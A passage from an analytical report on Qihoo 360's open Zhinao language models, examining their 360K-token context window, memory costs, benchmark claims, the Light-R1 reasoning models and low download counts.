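360's results with Llama 3 give some support to its method. It started from Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model and extended the window from 8K to 360K in one step by raising the base from 500,000 to 500 million. It then fine-tuned the model on its own long texts and on public data from another long-context project. The model scored 100% on the city-and-number test and 99.75% on the harder versions. 360 also tested another developer's Llama 3 model with a 262K window, which scored perfectly on the city-and-number test but poorly on the original test, so the difference between the tests isn't unique to Zhinao.

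Finding a needle is much easier than understanding a document. A model needs only one passage, and it can often find it by matching words, because the question usually repeats words from the needle. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) treats the basic test as largely solved for recent models, but notes that retrieval gets sharply worse when many relevant facts are scattered through the text. Inference can also fail where good models find simple lookup easy. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 extracted literal facts almost perfectly at every depth, while Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on logical inference dropped to nearly 50% in the middle of the text.

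A good needle score shows that the model can retrieve information from anywhere in the 360K window and use it in an answer. Reasoning requires that ability but also much more. A poor score would have shown that the window did not work.

### The second generation did worse on harder tests

360 published results for 360Zhinao2-7B on tests of more than retrieval. According to the documentation of LOOM-Scope, an evaluation toolkit, LooGLE's "long dependency" questions require a model to connect several pieces of evidence spread across a whole text. Loong spreads the evidence over multiple documents. LongBench-Chat uses realistic user requests, and L-Eval's closed-ended questions have fixed answers.

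| Test | 360Zhinao2-7B-Chat-32K | 360Zhinao2-7B-Chat-360K | GLM4-9B-Chat | InternLM2.5-7B-Chat | Yi-1.5-9B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LooGLE, long dependency | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Loong, Set 1 | 39.37 | 32.16 | 55.24 | 42.76 | 32.77 |
| LongBench-Chat | 5.44 | 5.08 | 6.60 | 5.70 | 4.70 |
| L-Eval, 96 questions | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| L-Eval, closed-ended | 60.48 | 53.00 | 63.96 | 61.64 | 56.22 |

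360Zhinao describes these models as having "ranked in the top tier". That overstates the results of the 32K model, which is close to InternLM2.5 on most tests but far behind GLM4 on Loong. It is wrong for the 360K model, which comes last on Loong and on L-Eval's closed-ended questions. Elsewhere on the same card, 360 lists the Yi model it compares against as a "16k" chat model. If 360 used that version here too, its 360K model lost on two of the five tests to a model with a window less than a twentieth as long.

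Comparing 360's own two models is more informative because they share a base model. The 360K version scores about seven points lower on both Loong and L-Eval's closed-ended questions, and leads only on LooGLE, by 0.01. The training recipe may be the cause. 360 says it raised the RoPE base to 1 million and then to 50 million for this generation. It had abandoned this two-step approach for the first generation because it made the 360K model worse on shorter texts. But 360 may have described the steps loosely and used 50 million throughout.

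360 calls all of these "32k benchmarks", and it truncated the LongBench-Chat inputs at 32K. Loong also has sets with documents of up to about 250,000 tokens, which would have suited a 360K model well, but 360 reported only the first set. Neither generation has published scores for reasoning over texts much longer than 32K.

### The cost of a full window

Long inputs need a lot of memory. To avoid repeating work for every new word, a model stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for each token in every layer. The configuration of the first 360K model specifies 32 layers, each with 32 sets of keys and values of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number:

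2 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 2 bytes = 524,288 bytes per token

Storing the keys and values for 360,000 tokens takes 189 gigabytes, compared with about 17 for a full 32K window. The weights take another 15.5, so one full-length document needs at least three GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. 360's compressed four-bit models don't solve this, because they shrink only the weights.

Long inputs are also slow to process, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length. Reading 360,000 tokens takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, almost nine-tenths of them for attention. At half their peak speed, the eight A800 GPUs that 360 used to run its Llama 3 version would take about half a minute to produce the first word of an answer. Splitting the text into eleven 32K chunks cuts the computation to about a fifth, and the chunks can be processed at the same time.

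360 made the same trade-off in its AI browser. It found the 360K model too slow for live use, so it ran that model offline and stored the results. For users who were waiting, the 32K model processed very long documents in chunks and combined the results into summaries, mind maps and answers. Chunking can miss connections between distant parts of a document, but given the scores above, it isn't clear that the 360K model would have caught many of them.

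### How long is 360K by later standards?

On the English model card, 360 calls 360K the longest context among Chinese open-source models at its release in April 2024. In the Chinese version, Qihoo 360 (2024) hedges the claim with 据了解, "it is understood". The claim is probably correct, since the best-known Chinese open-weight rivals, 01.AI's Yi-34B-200K and Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM2, offered about 200,000 tokens. It would not have held worldwide, because researchers at Berkeley had released LWM, a 7B model with a million-token window, that February. In June, Zhipu AI surpassed 360K with a million-token version of GLM-4-9B.

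By 2025 a million tokens was available at the same model size. Qwen lists a context of 1,010,000 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. For the larger Qwen3.8-27B, from 2026, Qwen gives 262,144 tokens as standard and up to 1,000,000 with an extension. Newer models also need far less memory for the same text, because they store fewer keys and values:

| Model | Maximum window (tokens) | Keys and values for 360,000 tokens |
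|---|---|---|
| 360Zhinao-7B-Chat-360K (April 2024) | 360,000 | 189 GB |
| 360Zhinao2-7B-Chat-360K (November 2024) | 360,000 | 47 GB |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M (2025) | 1,010,000 | 21 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 1,000,000 with extension | 24 GB |

In its second generation, 360 cut the memory needed to store keys and values to a quarter by sharing each set among four attention heads. Qwen3.8-27B goes further by using ordinary attention in only a quarter of its layers.

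Qihoo 360 did not continue the 360K line in its third generation and gave no reason. The sample fine-tuning script it published with that release in April 2025 sets a maximum length of 32,768 tokens. By then, anyone who needed a very long window could download Qwen's 7B model, which can hold a million tokens in about 58 gigabytes of memory. The first 360K model needs more than three times as much memory for 360,000 tokens.

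## What did the second and third generations improve, and who has used the models?

360's second generation of Zhinao models was much better than the first at mathematics and code, and the third was much better at multi-step reasoning. In 360's own tests, the third generation has the highest average of any model under 10 billion parameters, but the lead is narrow and different test settings could easily erase it. Few people seem to download the models. Most of 360's best open reasoning models are built on Qwen or DeepSeek models instead of Zhinao.

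### The second generation

360 trained 360Zhinao2-7B in two stages, according to its model card. The first stage used 10 trillion tokens and gradually lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. The second used another 100 billion tokens with a larger share of high-quality data, while the learning rate fell to zero. Many developers save their best text for the end because the small final steps help a model retain what it learned from that text.

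The table compares all three base models with the two strongest rivals in 360's tests. The first-generation scores come from an earlier round of testing, so small differences between them and the other scores mean little.

| Benchmark | First generation | Second | Third | Qwen2.5-7B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | 74.11 | 83.04 | 84.70 | 81.41 | 75.83 |
| CMMLU | 72.38 | 73.80 | 82.17 | 81.79 | 74.24 |
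| MMLU | 67.44 | 67.84 | 75.42 | 75.50 | 75.50 |
| BBH | 43.95 | 46.54 | 73.74 | 54.63 | 73.68 |
| HumanEval | 35.98 | 60.98 | 64.63 | 75.00 | 69.51 |
| MBPP | 42.40 | 54.00 | 67.80 | 60.00 | 60.00 |
| GSM8K | 53.83 | 75.51 | 78.77 | 79.76 | 78.54 |
| MATH | 16.38 | 38.34 | 37.60 | 38.00 | 26.86 |
| LAMBADA | 78.59 | 72.56 | 68.17 | 71.14 | 71.67 |
| Average of 5 Chinese tests | | 71.74 | 74.20 | 71.58 | 70.35 |
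| Average of all 22 tests | | 70.61 | 74.83 | 71.78 | 73.11 |

The second generation's MATH score more than doubled and its HumanEval score rose by 25 points, but its BBH score barely changed and was the lowest of the seven models in 360's table. Its overall average ranked third.

360 also says, correctly, that the model had the best Chinese average, but its lead over Qwen2.5-7B is only 0.16 points. One of the five Chinese tests, EPRSTMT, asks whether product reviews are positive or negative. Its scores are all multiples of 1/160, so it presumably has 160 questions, and two more wrong answers on it would have erased the lead.

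360Zhinao2-7B also has an unusually large gap between its scores on C-Eval and CMMLU, which are similar Chinese tests. It scored nine points higher on C-Eval, while none of the six rivals has a gap of more than five points. Its training data may have contained text very close to the C-Eval questions, or a formatting problem may have lowered its CMMLU score. Either explanation would fit the scores, and 360 doesn't comment on the gap.

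360 first trained the chat models with supervised fine-tuning on 500,000 examples, using a reward model to remove poor answers. It then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely and a rejected one less likely. The first round used pairs of answers that people had ranked. In later rounds, the chat model generated several answers to each request, the reward model scored them, and 360 trained on the best and worst. Because different versions were good at different skills, 360 then merged several into one model by combining their parameters.

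### The third generation

360Zhinao3-7B has the same architecture as the second-generation model. Qihoo 360 continued training that model on 700 billion more tokens, about 7% of the number already used, and attributes the improvement mainly to better data.

The published average rose by 4.22 points, from 70.61 for the second generation to 74.83 for the third. But the third generation's 22 scores in the table average 74.05, so the gain is 3.44 points unless one of the scores is a misprint. The published averages for the second generation, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B all match their scores.

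The BBH score rose by 27.2 points, which adds 1.24 points to the 22-test average. That is 29% of the published gain in the average, or 36% of the recalculated gain. Scores on the other 21 tests rose by 2.3 points on average, so the model also improved more broadly. MBPP, CMMLU and MMLU account for much of the remaining gain.

Such a short period of extra training rarely raises BBH so much. 360 may have added many worked solutions to the data, which would teach the model to reason in steps and also to present its answers in the form the test expects. Some of the gain could then come from better formatting, but 360 doesn't describe the new data in enough detail to check.

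Scores fell on MATH, LAMBADA and three reading-comprehension tests, mostly by less than a point. The LAMBADA score fell by 4.4 points, and the third generation came last of eight models on that test, where the first generation had beaten all its rivals.

### Do the "first places" hold up?

360Zhinao3-7B has the highest average in 360's table, even with the recalculated figure, and ranks first on seven of the 22 tests. Some of these leads are tiny. It beats GLM-4-9B on BBH by 0.06 points and its closest rivals on EPRSTMT by one question.

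The bigger problem is that 360 ran the comparison, and its figures for other models can be far from those their developers publish. Qwen gives these scores for the same Qwen2.5-7B base model:

| Benchmark | 360's figure | Qwen's figure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 75.50 | 74.2 |
| BBH | 54.63 | 70.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.00 | 63.7 |
| HellaSwag | 72.76 | 80.2 |
| MATH | 38.00 | 49.8 |
| GSM8K | 79.76 | 85.4 |
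| HumanEval | 75.00 | 57.9 |
| MBPP | 60.00 | 74.9 |

Gaps like these can arise without bad faith, from differences in how the tests are run. Testers usually show a base model a few solved examples first, and the number and wording of those examples affect its score. Qwen used three for BBH and four for MATH, while 360 doesn't say how many it used. On multiple-choice tests, a tester can list the options and ask for a letter, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. The two methods can give very different scores, which may explain the gap on ARC-Challenge.

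360 reports a HumanEval coding score of 5.49 for Google's Gemma 2 9B, or nine problems out of 164, while the Qwen team measured 37.8 for the same model. 360 probably marked most of Gemma's correct answers as wrong.

360's choices do not consistently lower Qwen2.5-7B's scores, since three of the eight figures it reports for the model are higher than Qwen's own. Replacing all eight with Qwen's figures raises Qwen2.5-7B's average from 71.78 to 72.73, still behind 360Zhinao3-7B. Taking the higher figure each time gives 74.31, slightly ahead of 360Zhinao3-7B. That isn't a fair comparison either, because 360's model might also do better under Qwen's settings, but it shows that the choice of figures can change which model ranks first. The second generation's claim to be first on MATH is weaker still. Its model led Qwen2.5-7B by 0.34 points in 360's table, but Qwen's own figure for Qwen2.5-7B is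 11 points higher than the 360 model's score.

The chat claims have the same problem, and Qwen's figures put Qwen ahead on both tests the two companies have in common. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit, and its strict score counts only requests where the model followed every instruction.

| Chat model | MT-bench | IFEval, strict |
|---|---|---|
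| 360Zhinao2-7B-Chat-4K | 7.86 | 57.7 |
| 360Zhinao3-7B-Instruct | 8.17 | 62.6 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 8.08 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 360's figures | 8.07 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen's figures | 8.75 | 71.2 |

360 says its third-generation chat model ranks first among similar open models on MT-bench and has the best IFEval score at the 7B size. Qwen's figures contradict both claims. The gap on MT-bench could come from a different version of the GPT-4 judge. IFEval doesn't use a judge, so differences in the system prompt, the maximum answer length or the random sampling of answers are more likely causes of that gap. 360 also claims first place on CFBench, which tests requests with many constraints. Its model met every constraint in 52% of requests, compared with 48% for GLM-4-9B-Chat and 46% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen's report doesn't include a CFBench score.

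In April 2025, 360 also compared its model with the same six rivals it had tested in November 2024, all released between May and September 2024. Newer models were available. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025), a study from the same month, used InternLM3-8B, while 360 compared its model with the older InternLM2.5-7B. Two weeks after 360's release, Alibaba published Qwen3, which included an 8B model. 360's claim to have the best model under 10 billion parameters was therefore already doubtful when it was made, and soon out of date.

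### The O1.5 reasoning model

360 made its long-reasoning model, 360Zhinao3-7B-O1.5, by applying its Light-R1 method to the third-generation chat model. Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Light-R1*, describe how they first used the method on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model:

1. They collected about a million public mathematics questions with known answers and removed those that matched benchmark questions.
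2. They had a small model attempt the questions and kept about 76,000 that it often got wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, wrote solutions, and they fine-tuned the Qwen model on the correct ones.
3. They fine-tuned it again on about 3,000 questions that even DeepSeek-R1 did not solve reliably.
4. They used DPO, with DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions as the preferred answers and the model's own mistakes as the rejected ones, then merged several versions.

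AIME is a difficult American school mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. The Qwen model's score on the 2024 questions rose from 16.6% to 69.0% after the first round of fine-tuning, 73.0% after the second and 76.6% in the final model. Most of the gain therefore came from imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

Wen and colleagues also used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, on a 14B model. The model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The researchers kept only questions that a smaller model solved between 25% and 62.5% of the time, because a model learns little from questions it always or never gets right.

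For O1.5, 360 lists further fine-tuning on long reasoning, "RFT" (probably fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers) and GRPO. It doesn't say how much data it used. It published these scores, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360Zhinao3-7B-O1.5 | 360Zhinao3-7B-Instruct | 54.2 | 36.3 | 40.0 |
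| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.3 | 23.3 | 42.4 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.0 | 33.3 | 49.3 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59.1 | 44.3 | 49.4 |

360 says O1.5 is somewhat behind OpenThinker2-7B but better than every earlier model that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. 360 understates O1.5's results in mathematics, where it leads OpenThinker2-7B by three to four points, although it trails by nine on science. The claim about earlier models is wrong on science, where the original OpenThinker-7B scores higher than O1.5.

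The leads in mathematics are also uncertain. Wen and colleagues found that a model's AIME score can vary by more than three points between tests when each test averages 16 or fewer attempts, so they averaged 64. 360 doesn't say how many it used for O1.5. It also reports two different AIME 2025 scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 33.3 in the O1.5 table and 39.2 in the Light-R1 paper.

The low science score is consistent with a known side effect of the method. Light-R1's 32B model lost almost four points on GPQA in its second round of fine-tuning, a drop that Wen and colleagues attribute to the heavy focus on mathematics.

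A month before O1.5, 360 released Light-R1-7B-DS, which doesn't use a Zhinao base. It scores higher than O1.5 on all three tests, so on these scores it is the better choice of 360's two 7B reasoning models. It needed training on only the 3,000 hardest questions because DeepSeek had already trained its starting model to reason.

### Rankings, press and downloads

360's best claim on a public leaderboard is for its search models. In May 2024 it announced that 360Zhinao-search and 360Zhinao-1.8B-Reranking ranked first for retrieval and reranking on C-MTEB, a Chinese benchmark for models that compare texts. According to its model card, the reranker averaged 70.13, against 70.00 for the runner-up, piccolo-large-zh-v2. The reranker was first on only one of the four reranking datasets and fourth on both medical ones. 360 fine-tuned it on those four datasets alone, so the result is weak evidence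 of how well it would rank other kinds of documents.

Competition in this field has since grown. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) introduced a new family of search and reranking models in June. In August, the *QZhou-Embedding Technical Report* (2025) compared its model with the leaders of the overall English and Chinese rankings, and none of the leaders it names is from 360. Overall rankings cover much more than search, so 360's absence doesn't show how its models would rank on retrieval or reranking alone.

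Other outside sources covered the hosted models. HKU Business School's *General LLMs* lists 360GPT_S2_V9, GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models that the University of Hong Kong assessed in Chinese. The other models on the list suggest that it dates from around the end of 2023, before 360 had published any weights. Huanqiu's *《人工智能大模型体验报告2.0》发布*, an undated article on a Chinese news site, reports that a 500-question test put Zhinao in China's first tier. It also promotes 360's search engine and business products, so it is closer to advertising than to independent evidence.

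*Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* is more informative about the downloadable models, because it selected "top-performing models with significant traction" that have 7 to 9 billion parameters. It tested six models from Chinese developers, including the 2023 model Baichuan2-7B, but none from 360.

Download counts point the same way. Hugging Face shows how often people downloaded a model in the previous month:

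| Model | Account | Date of count | Monthly downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360Zhinao-7B-Base | qihoo360 | About late 2024 | 42 |
| 360Zhinao-search | qihoo360 | About late 2024 | 616 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen | About late 2024 | 82,000 |
| 360Zhinao-7B-Base | 360ZhiNao | June 2026 | 18 |
| 360Zhinao2-7B-Base | 360ZhiNao | June 2026 | 10 |
| fg-clip2-base | qihoo360 | May 2026 | 6,150 |

The earlier figures come from Qihoo 360 and from zh-ai-community's *LLMs < 10B Base*, a list of small Chinese models. Qwen's base model is about 2,000 times ahead of 360's in those figures.

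These counts understate total use. 360 publishes the same models under two Hugging Face accounts, and an undated copy of *360Zhinao2 7B Base* shows 14 monthly downloads on the second. The company also put the first two generations on ModelScope, a Chinese site that is easier to reach from mainland China, and one download can serve many users. Still, downloads from a few uncounted accounts can't plausibly close a gap of that size.

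Qihoo 360 can attract users on Hugging Face with other kinds of model. In May 2026, fg-clip2-base, which matches images with text, had 6,150 monthly downloads, and RzenEmbed, a search model, had 210. With only 0.4 billion parameters, fg-clip2-base takes little compute to run, and it does a more specialised job than a general chat model.

Custom code may be one obstacle to using the 7B models. vLLM, a popular program for running language models on a server, didn't support the Zhinao architecture, so 360 tells users to install a particular version, copy a file into vLLM's folders and add a line to another file. Qwen's models don't require these steps. The third-generation instructions specify vLLM 0.6.0, which was already seven months old when those models were released, so users who follow them miss later improvements. But the extra work is unlikely to be the main reason for the low download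 counts, since 360's Light-R1-32B loads without custom code and had only six monthly downloads on the 360ZhiNao account.

### Open models on other companies' bases

360 was building on other companies' models almost from the start of its open releases. 360CVGroup's *Model Card for 360VL* describes a chatbot for images that uses Meta's Llama 3 8B as its language model. 360 trained the chatbot in April 2024, the month it released 360Zhinao-7B.

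By early 2025, 360 was doing the same for its most ambitious reasoning models. It released 360ZhiNao's *Light-R1-32B* on 4 March, six weeks before the third Zhinao generation. The model scored 76.6 on AIME 2024 and 64.6 on AIME 2025, compared with 72.6 and 54.9 for DeepSeek's 32B reasoning model.

360 put the training cost at about $1,000, for six hours on what the model card calls "12 x H800 machines". The paper says 12 GPUs, which would mean about $14 per GPU-hour. Eight GPUs per machine would make it a more believable $1.70. The estimate covers only the last step, not what Alibaba spent on the Qwen model or the cost of generating solutions with DeepSeek-R1. 360 also released the training data and code, which it has never done for a Zhinao base model.

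360ZhiNao and Peking University built *TinyR1-32B-Preview* from DeepSeek's 32B model. The team fine-tuned separate versions for mathematics, code and science on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, then merged them. The merged model scored 78.1 on AIME 2024, close to the full DeepSeek-R1's 79.8, with about 5% of the parameters. It also beat the mathematics version by five points, but some of that gap could be chance because the team averaged only 16 attempts per question. On code, it scored about two points below the code version and four points below DeepSeek-R1.

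360 warns in TinyR1's model card that the model is experimental, not intended for general users and in need of better safety measures. The Zhinao cards have no such warning.
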